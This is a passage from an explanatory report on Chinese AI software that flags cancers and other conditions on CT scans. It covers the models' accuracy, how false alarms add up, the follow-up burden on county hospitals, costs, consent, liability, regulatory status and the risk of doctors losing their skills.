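Selecting patients by CT also means that people whose lesions EAGLE misses don't get an endoscopy. 申's account of the simulation doesn't give their number, but EAGLE's sensitivity in other tests allows an estimate. Suppose that 5,900 people have 100 lesions between them, and that EAGLE catches 90% of cancers and 52.5% of precancerous lesions:

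| What the 100 lesions are | Endoscopies needed | Lesions found | Lesions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cancers | 1,710 | 90 | 10 |
| Half cancers, half precancerous | 1,350 | 71 | 29 |
| All precancerous | 1,000 | 53 | 47 |

EAGLE may have missed fewer cases in Suining, because the researchers set it to a more sensitive mode there. But a programme that screens people who feel well is likely to find many precancerous lesions, so missing a quarter of the total is quite possible.

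Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen without the software. If all 5,900 people would otherwise have had an endoscopy, using EAGLE to choose patients would avoid thousands of examinations but leave some lesions undetected. If doctors could perform only 1,350 endoscopies, they would find 71 lesions by examining the people EAGLE flagged, compared with about 23 by choosing people from this group at random. Most of China is much closer to the second situation.

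### The liver model and RADAR

Unlike the other models, DAMO Academy's liver model, LiON, reads contrast-enhanced CT. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, describe it as a safety net for cancers that busy radiologists miss. In two months of everyday use, it read scans of more than 10,000 patients and helped doctors find 15 metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere) they had overlooked. According to 夏, finding them changed the patients' treatment. Deep News' *Alibaba DAMO Academy's Liver Cancer AI Detects 15 Missed Cases* calls them malignant tumours and says most were about one centimetre across.

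That is roughly one overlooked cancer in 670 patients, a far higher yield than PANDA's or COCA's. But these patients were having a scan with dye, so many of them probably already had cancer or were suspected of having it. Finding a metastasis can spare someone the wrong treatment, but it isn't early detection in a healthy person. The trial also had no comparison group.

RADAR, published in *Science* on 18 September 2026, covers much more. It uses a single model to check 18 abdominal organs and other structures for 146 conditions. In their abstract, the developers call these "imaging findings", which is more accurate than the newspapers' "diseases" because a finding can be harmless.

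DAMO Academy says that a model for one disease usually takes two years to train, largely because doctors have to outline so many lesions. RADAR learned from more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced scans and radiologists' reports on them, without any hand-drawn outlines. It first identifies each organ, then learns to match that part of the image with the radiologist's description of it. For example, the model gradually learns what a gallstone looks like from many scans in which radiologists reported one.

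The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that RADAR had an average AUC of 0.913 in nearly 40,000 ordinary examinations. In a test on 300 patients, it did better than 23 of 26 radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior. With its help, radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and they read each scan 30.7% faster. The developers have released the code and the trained model, so outsiders can test it, which they can't easily do with PANDA.

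RADAR isn't suitable for screening healthy people because it needs a contrast-enhanced CT, which is hard to justify for someone who feels well. Retraining it on non-contrast scans probably wouldn't solve this, because a model trained on radiologists' reports can learn to find only what radiologists notice, and they rarely notice an early tumour without contrast. PANDA and EAGLE can find such tumours on non-contrast scans because their labels came from clearer tests.

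Checking healthy people for all 146 conditions would also cause many false alarms. Even with a specificity of 99% for each condition, RADAR would give at least one false alarm to about 77% of people who had none of them, assuming its errors were unrelated.

### How the false alarms add up

The same problem affects the screening models on a smaller scale. PANDA's specificity is 99.9%, COCA's is 99.8% and EAGLE's is 99.2%. If their errors are independent, the share of healthy people whom at least one of them flags is:

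1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.992) = 0.011, or 1.1%

Adding GRAPE makes a dramatic difference:

| Models used | Healthy people flagged per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| PANDA | 100 |
| PANDA and COCA | 300 |
| PANDA, COCA and EAGLE | 1,100 |
| All four, with GRAPE's specificity in Fenghua | 5,900 |
| All four, with GRAPE's specificity in Pingyang | 14,800 |

The errors are probably not fully independent, since a blurred scan, for example, might cause errors in several models at once. But this hardly changes the result. Without GRAPE, the other three models together must flag between 0.8% of healthy people, which is EAGLE's rate alone, and 1.1%, which is the sum of the three rates.

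The health of the people screened matters more. If EAGLE's specificity were 99.94%, as it was among people at check-ups, the three models would flag only about 360 people per 100,000. EAGLE's alerts would also be right much more often. China had about 200,000 new cases of oesophageal cancer in 2024, or roughly 14 per 100,000 people. If 14 people in a group of 100,000 had the disease, EAGLE would find about 13 of them. At a specificity of 99.2%, it would also raise 800 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. At 99.94%, it would raise 60 false alarms, and about 17% of its alerts would be right.

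If GRAPE checked 100 million scans a year, roughly the number of non-contrast scans taken in China, it would raise nearly five million false alarms at its Fenghua specificity and 14 million at its Pingyang specificity. The real numbers would be lower because not every scan shows the stomach, but even a few million extra gastroscopies would be a heavy burden on a country that performs 30 million a year. GRAPE therefore makes more sense for choosing people for a planned stomach screening programme than for automatically checking every scan. The researchers expect to use different thresholds for the two purposes.

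The system in Hangzhou's Yuhang district checks each scan for several diseases. It has flagged nearly one scan in ten, though some of those alerts were correct.

### Cancers that already have a screening test

The biggest doubt about screening for pancreatic cancer is whether it helps people live longer. That doubt is much smaller for bowel cancer. *Deep learning in CT colonography* notes that colonoscopy and stool tests for hidden blood both reduce deaths from the disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening everyone between 45 and 75.

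But other tests can help prevent bowel cancer as well as find it. The disease usually starts as a polyp, a small growth that takes years to turn malignant, and a doctor can remove it during a colonoscopy before it does. Even a stool test finds about 40% of large precancerous polyps, according to *CT colonography*, a review of a special CT scan of the inflated bowel. That scan finds at least 90% of them. COCA looks only for cancer, so it might find the disease earlier but can't do much to prevent it.

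COCA could be most useful for people who skip the other tests. About 76% of deaths from bowel cancer are among people who weren't screened in time, and they don't have to do anything for COCA unless it raises an alert. But some people may assume a clean CT means they don't need a colonoscopy, so hospitals should tell patients plainly that it doesn't replace one.

Stomach cancer is an intermediate case. *Cluster-Induced Mask Transformers for Effective Opportunistic Gastric Cancer Screening*, DAMO Academy's 2023 paper on a forerunner of GRAPE, says that no guideline recommends a screening test for it. Yet Japan and South Korea have had national endoscopy programmes since 1983 and 1999. The GRAPE paper credits these programmes with reducing deaths, but argues that most countries can't afford to examine everyone this way. There is good reason to think that finding stomach cancer early helps,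 and these countries need a cheap way to choose whom to examine. GRAPE would have to catch more of the early cancers to meet that need well.

The evidence is weaker for the oesophagus. According to *Effects of deep learning on radiologists' and radiology residents' performance* (2023), no screening test had been shown to reduce deaths from oesophageal cancer, and American doctors didn't recommend screening the general public. As with PANDA, the basic question is therefore whether screening with EAGLE would reduce deaths. But treating an early lesion through an endoscope is far less dangerous than operating on the pancreas, so an unnecessary treatment would usually do less harm.

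Lung cancer screening may be the best place to start using EAGLE. The Task Force already recommends low-dose chest CT for some heavy smokers, and smoking also raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, so EAGLE could check a higher-risk group without extra scans. Its sensitivity on low-dose scans was 88.4%, almost the same as at the normal dose.

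## Can county hospitals use the software and act on its alerts?

County hospitals can run the software on scans from their existing CT machines, but it is much less clear that they can act on its alerts. None of them seems to have published how many alerts it received, how many patients came back for tests or how many cancers doctors confirmed.

### How far the software has spread

Xinhua reports that PANDA has been "deployed" at "remote county facilities" in Zhejiang, Yunnan, Hunan and Shanxi, but it doesn't name them or say how many there are. China has nearly 1,900 counties and county-level cities, so the number could be anywhere from four hospitals to several hundred. The word "deployed" suggests ordinary use, but two weeks earlier Wang described the Yunnan site as a rural clinic that was testing the software.

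China Daily's *AI assists multi-cancer early detection* (2024) describes a "public welfare" pilot that Alibaba ran with the health commission of Lishui, the city that administers Jingning, a mountainous county in southern Zhejiang. By March 2024, Lishui Central Hospital and Jingning County People's Hospital were using the software to look for 13 conditions, including pancreatic cancer, osteoporosis and fatty liver. No results from the pilot have appeared since.

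Both hospitals are also sites in Jin's trial of 5,000 people, which TrialX lists as still recruiting in May 2026. But Jingning has only about 110,000 inhabitants, of whom about 14 would develop pancreatic cancer in a typical year, so its share of the 5,000 participants might not include any cases.

The best local figures come from Yuhang, where the software checks scans for several diseases and doctors had confirmed 130 cancers and other critical illnesses by October 2026. 王 and colleagues describe one patient, a 66-year-old man named Li, who had a CT at his community health centre as part of a check-up for older people. A high-risk warning appeared beside the image almost as soon as the scan ended. The centre referred him to a district hospital, where doctors diagnosed early stomach cancer, and he soon had surgery. But Yuhang is a prosperous part of Hangzhou and home to Alibaba's headquarters,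 so Li had excellent hospitals nearby, while a farmer in Yunnan may live hours from one.

Other hospitals have offered AI screening for a limited time. 夏, 刘 and colleagues (2026), in *厦门市中医院推出平扫CT+AI消化道早癌免费筛查惠民活动*, report that a city hospital in Xiamen, on the south-east coast, offered free AI checks for five cancers from 29 June to 15 July 2026. They don't say who made the software. People had to book a CT of the chest and abdomen and pay for it themselves. This isn't opportunistic screening, because anyone who came because of the offer was exposed to radiation from a scan that no doctor had ordered.

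| Place | Type of place | How hospitals use the software | Results so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jingning, Zhejiang | Rural county | Pilot by 2024, then a trial | None reported |
| Yunnan | Rural clinic | Test | None reported |
| Hunan and Shanxi | Counties | Unclear | None reported |
| Yuhang, Hangzhou | City district | Local screening service since May 2026 | 130 cancers and other critical illnesses |
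| Xiamen | City hospital | Free offer lasting 17 days | None reported |
| Ningbo | City hospital | Trial since November 2024 | 84 pancreatic cancers |

陈然 adds that several public hospitals and Meinian, a large chain of check-up centres, use DAMO Academy's cancer software. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cities, although Xinhua presents counties as benefiting most.

### The Xinjiang system

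A different system has reached far more small clinics. *AI cancer detection boosts healthcare* (Mao and Wang, 2026) describes software built in 2020 by a team led by Liu Wen, a professor at the Xinjiang Institute of Engineering. It was designed to detect breast and thyroid cancers and now covers 12 areas of the body, including the abdomen. Since May 2023, Liu has promoted it at more than 100 primary care institutions across Xinjiang, a region in the far west where patients often travel far to see a specialist. Doctors there have used it in over 1.3 million screenings.

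Those screenings should not count as evidence for PANDA. Mao and Wang don't say what kind of scan the system reads, but it probably isn't CT, because doctors usually examine the breast and thyroid with ultrasound. With ultrasound, the patient is still in the room when the doctor sees something suspicious, so nobody has to phone them a week later.

The report also leaves out how many cancers the system found and how many healthy people it flagged. It gives an accuracy of over 96% in telling benign tumours from malignant ones, which could be very good or nearly worthless, depending on how many of the tumours were malignant. If 4% were, a program that called every tumour benign would be right 96% of the time.

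Liu's team has also trained more than 9,000 medical staff in 27 sessions. The sessions averaged over 330 people, too many for much supervised practice. Still, the project shows that small, remote clinics will use such software if someone visits to introduce it.

### Why counties might gain most

In a survey by radiologists at Shanghai's Changzheng Hospital in the first half of 2022, 73.9% of China's top-level hospitals had AI software to help read scans, compared with 10.1% of primary care institutions, which have the fewest experts. County hospitals fall between the two, and the gap has probably narrowed since.

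PANDA's reader study showed that less experienced doctors have more to gain from the software. According to The Paper, DAMO Academy's RADAR model raised junior radiologists' sensitivity above that of senior ones in some tests, but those tests used contrast-enhanced scans.

Small hospitals also have the necessary scanners. 郜 and 张 quote Kai Cao as saying that many community health centres in Shanghai now have a CT scanner, which he considers a precondition for this kind of screening. Shanghai is China's richest city, but 申 argues that poorer areas where oesophageal cancer is common could also use their existing CT scanners for a first check, without buying new equipment.

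Oesophageal cancer is the clearest case for using such software in the countryside. It is much more common there than in cities, and the areas with the most patients often have the fewest doctors who can perform an endoscopy. Training a doctor to perform one takes three to five years, and each examination takes 20 to 30 minutes. An endoscopy costs 200 to 300 yuan without sedation, but most people prefer to be sedated, which raises the price to around 1,000 yuan. Choosing patients by CT would let these doctors find more cancers with the same number of examinations.

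Pancreatic cancer is a weaker case. It is rarer, and the treatment is an operation that few county hospitals should attempt.

### How many alerts would a county hospital get?

Suppose a county hospital takes 20,000 non-contrast scans of the chest and abdomen a year. Its workload would depend mostly on how many diseases the software looks for:

| | PANDA alone, at Ningbo's rates up to the end of 2025 | Several diseases, at Yuhang's rates |
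| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts per year | About 160 | About 1,900 |
| Alerts per week | 3 | 37 |
| Confirmed diagnoses per year | 2 or 3 | About 18 |

One radiologist could easily review three alerts a week. At five minutes each, even 1,900 alerts a year would take about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

Contacting patients would be harder. In Ningbo, doctors wanted to follow up about one alert in five. At that rate, the hospital would have to phone about 30 people a year if it used only PANDA, but nearly 400 if it checked for several diseases. Someone would have to explain each finding, arrange the tests and call again if people didn't come. A county hospital could sensibly start with one or two models that raise few false alarms, and add others once it knows it can handle the extra work.

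### Following one alert

The first obstacle may be old computers. A CT scan consists of hundreds of images, and Zhu told Wang that his hospital's ageing hardware has trouble processing that much data. PANDA froze several times when he tried to open it. His is a university hospital in a wealthy coastal city, so hospitals in poorer counties will probably have the same problem.

The software also has to work with each hospital's own records system and routines. Jin told 郜 and 张 that his team had spent much of the past year on this, and called it an enormous engineering job. The work may become easier. DoNews's *西门子医疗与达摩院合作推进AI多病种早筛* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that Siemens Healthineers agreed in November 2026 to build DAMO Academy's software into its imaging equipment. That would help only hospitals that buy new scanners.

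Next, a doctor has to review the alert. In Jin's trial, two radiologists do this independently. A county hospital may not have two to spare, and its radiologists may not be able to see what the software has marked. Scans are digital files, so the hospital could easily send them to a specialist in a city. But the specialist would need time set aside to review them, and Zhu's own team in Ningbo is already overstretched.

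If the doctor thinks the alert might be right, someone has to call the patient. The Ningbo hospital doesn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up. Zhu also worries that some people will refuse to come, because widespread corruption in Chinese healthcare has made patients suspicious of doctors who recommend more tests. Even Fang, who had recently visited the hospital, nearly hung up when it called.

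A call from a doctor the patient already knows would probably work better. In Yuhang's version of this, community clinics do the first scan, the district hospital makes the diagnosis, larger hospitals treat difficult cases and family doctors keep track of the patients. A village or township doctor could do the same in a rural county, and visit anyone who didn't answer the phone.

Better still, hospitals could avoid having to call patients back. Li's alert appeared within minutes, whereas Fang's came days after he had gone home. 陈然 describes how DAMO Academy's model for aortic dissection, which reads non-contrast scans of emergency patients, can speed up diagnosis. With the software, the share of cases that doctors missed at first fell from 48.8% to 4.8%, and the average time to diagnosis fell from 4.3 hours to 1.7. Doctors could act on the results because the patients were still at the hospital.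 A suspected pancreatic tumour is less urgent, but a hospital that reviewed alerts before patients left could arrange the next test on the spot.

The follow-up test after an alert is usually a contrast-enhanced CT. A digest of Cui's report says that contrast-enhanced CT, MRI and endoscopic ultrasound are not widely available at lower-level hospitals. Many county hospitals can probably do a contrast-enhanced CT, though, since it needs only a dye injector and the scanner they already have. Endoscopic ultrasound is likely to be the scarcest of the three, because it needs a special instrument and a doctor trained to use it.

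A patient with a confirmed tumour should normally go to an expert centre in a city for surgery. Patients whose tests find nothing also need follow-up, as in Jin's trial.

After an alert, a patient can miss out on treatment at any step. Suppose PANDA flags 100 people with early cancer, and each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time: the doctor takes the alert seriously, someone reaches the patient, the patient comes for tests, and surgeons operate. Only 41 of the 100 would have surgery (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). At 95% per step, 81 would. Improving these steps could save more people than improving the algorithm.

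The 80% figure may be too high, since only three of the 16 people advised to have a gastroscopy after an oesophageal alert had one.

### Who pays?

Patients pay nothing extra unless the hospital calls them back. They may then need a contrast-enhanced CT, which costs 600 to 900 yuan before insurance. The average rural income in China was about 23,000 yuan in 2024, so 900 yuan is about two weeks' income. Patients may also have to pay for travel and lose several days' work. A false alarm therefore costs more, relative to income, in a poor county than in Ningbo.

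Public insurance doesn't pay hospitals extra for AI. In November 2024 the National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs the insurance system, issued pricing guidelines for radiology that let a hospital use AI to help with a reading but not charge more for it. This protects patients from a new fee, but a county hospital has to find the money for the software elsewhere, and medical AI can easily cost several hundred thousand yuan. A small hospital would spread that cost over fewer scans than a large one.

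When free pilots end, somebody will have to pay for the software, the computers and the staff who make the calls, and the reports on Jingning and Xiamen don't specify who. 夏 reports hopes that a single general model will make AI much cheaper for small hospitals to run, but that model, RADAR, works only on contrast-enhanced CT.

Under the pricing rule, a hospital earns nothing when PANDA reads a scan but can charge for the tests that follow an alert. Patients who suspect a money-making scheme are probably wrong about Zhu's motives, but hospitals do have a financial interest in calling them back. Hospitals could ease this suspicion by making the first follow-up test free. At Ningbo's rates, the hospital in the example would pay for about 30 tests a year, costing at most about 30,000 yuan in total.

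### Do patients know that software reads their scans?

Fang's reaction to the call suggests that he didn't know AI would read his scan. Qiu later told Wang that he didn't use AI or understand how it worked, but that doesn't show whether anyone had mentioned it before his scan. The people who took up the Xiamen offer certainly knew, because the hospital advertised the AI reading.

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats medical information as sensitive and generally requires separate consent before anyone processes it. A hospital might claim one of the law's exceptions by arguing that checking a scan thoroughly is part of the care the patient asked for. That argument is reasonable for the organ the doctor wanted to examine, but weaker when software searches the rest of the scan for a disease the patient never asked about, especially if the hospital is also collecting data for a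 trial.

Hospitals could easily tell patients in advance. A sentence on the appointment slip could explain that software will also check the scan for signs of certain cancers, that the hospital may phone, and that most people who get such a call don't have cancer. Patients who didn't want this could say so. The others would be less frightened by a call and less likely to take it for a scam.

### Who is responsible for an alert nobody follows up?

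China's Civil Code makes a hospital liable if its staff harm a patient by failing to meet the medical standard of the time. A patient harmed by a defective device can claim against either the manufacturer or the hospital. It is uncertain how a court would apply these rules to an alert from PANDA.

Liability for a missed tumour would probably depend on how the hospital handled the alert. A radiologist who reviewed the alert, saw nothing and recorded the reasons would have a fairly good defence, because PANDA is often wrong and specialists might well have agreed with the radiologist. A hospital that never opened the alert would have a weaker defence, because it chose to run the software and its computer would hold a dated record of the suspicious spot.

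A hospital is in the worst position when its doctors decide that a patient needs follow-up but nobody has time to call, as the Ningbo hospital has described. A doctor, not just the software, has then judged that the patient may be ill. If the patient later dies of pancreatic cancer, the family is unlikely to accept a staff shortage as an excuse, and a judge may not either.

Once a county hospital uses PANDA, it can no longer say that nobody was looking at the pancreas on a chest scan. A hospital that can't follow up the alerts should probably wait before switching the software on, since it would take on the legal risk without giving patients much benefit.

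### What the Chinese government wants

In November 2025 the National Health Commission and four other government bodies issued the guidelines that Xinhua mentions. Under their targets for 2030, AI should help with diagnosis and treatment in almost all primary care institutions, and hospitals of the second level and above should commonly use it to help read medical images. China ranks its hospitals in three levels, and most county hospitals are in the second or third.

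The targets will push county hospitals to adopt software like PANDA. But they concern how many institutions use AI, not how many patients it helps. A hospital could meet them by installing a program whose alerts nobody has time to read. A more useful target would be the share of alerts that a doctor reviews within a week, or the share of patients who complete their tests.

### Has anyone approved PANDA?

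China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, had approved about 150 AI medical devices by mid-2025. PANDA wasn't one of them, and Cui reported in June 2025 that it was still in clinical evaluation.

The software probably still lacks approval. According to a DoNews brief from November 2026, DAMO Academy's technology has entered China's "green channel" for innovative medical devices, which gives a product priority in the regulator's queue. The brief doesn't mention an approval, which the companies would very likely have announced along with their deal to build the software into scanners.

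Chinese rules bar hospitals from using unregistered devices in ordinary care but allow them to test the devices in clinical trials, which is why the Ningbo hospital runs PANDA as a trial. The legal basis is less clear in Yuhang, where officials describe a service for residents. Counties that want to adopt the software permanently will need to know what legal basis they can use, because a trial ends and usually has the support of a research team.

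The American "breakthrough device" status doesn't fill this gap. Liu (2025) reported it in *FDA calls Alibaba's AI model for early pancreatic cancer screening a breakthrough*, based on DAMO Academy's own announcement in April 2025. The Food and Drug Administration gives the status to devices that could diagnose or treat a life-threatening condition more effectively than existing ones. The developer gets more advice from the agency and a faster review, as the headline of Xinmei Shen's *Alibaba's AI cancer detection tool clears FDA hurdle for faster approval process* suggests. The developer still has to prove that the device is safe and effective before selling it in the United States.

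Chinese coverage tends to treat the status as more significant than this. 郜 and 张 present it as a result of PANDA's outstanding accuracy, and Zhao calls it an encouraging sign of "scientific merit". The agency does look at early evidence, so the status has some value. But by mid-2025 the agency had given it to more than 1,000 devices and had authorised fewer than 200 of them for sale.

### Will doctors lose their skills?

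Some Chinese doctors worry more about how AI affects the people who use it than about whether it works. Zhang Wenhong, a Shanghai infectious-disease specialist who became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic, warned in early 2026 that young doctors who rely on AI before learning to make diagnoses themselves won't be able to tell when it is wrong. This matters especially in county hospitals, where a young radiologist may have no senior colleague to ask.

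The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot polyps. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% afterwards.

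That drop within a few months is worrying, but the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Colonoscopy also differs from reading a scan because the doctor has to steer the camera while searching.

Supporters of PANDA have a good reply to the concern that it will erode radiologists' skills. The software does checks that nobody was doing and that radiologists never learned to do, such as examining the pancreas on a chest scan.

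The reply works less well for abdominal scans, where radiologists are supposed to look at the pancreas. They might start to skip it because the software has already checked it. The direct harm would probably be small. In the reader study by Cao and colleagues, PANDA alone detected about 95% of lesions and the readers about 80%. If their errors were unrelated, together they would detect 99%, so relying on PANDA alone would miss about four more lesions in every 100.

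A greater danger is that doctors will be less careful with organs the software doesn't cover. PANDA doesn't look for kidney tumours, for example, but a tired radiologist who knows that AI has read the scan may check the kidneys less closely too.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by having radiologists finish their reports before they see any alerts. Trainees would then keep practising and could learn from the lesions they had missed. But reports take time, and some patients will have gone home before the alert appears. Li's hospital could act while he was still there because the alert appeared beside his scan at once. A county hospital that protects its doctors' skills this way would have to phone some patients after they had left, unless its radiologists can write their reports while the patients wait.
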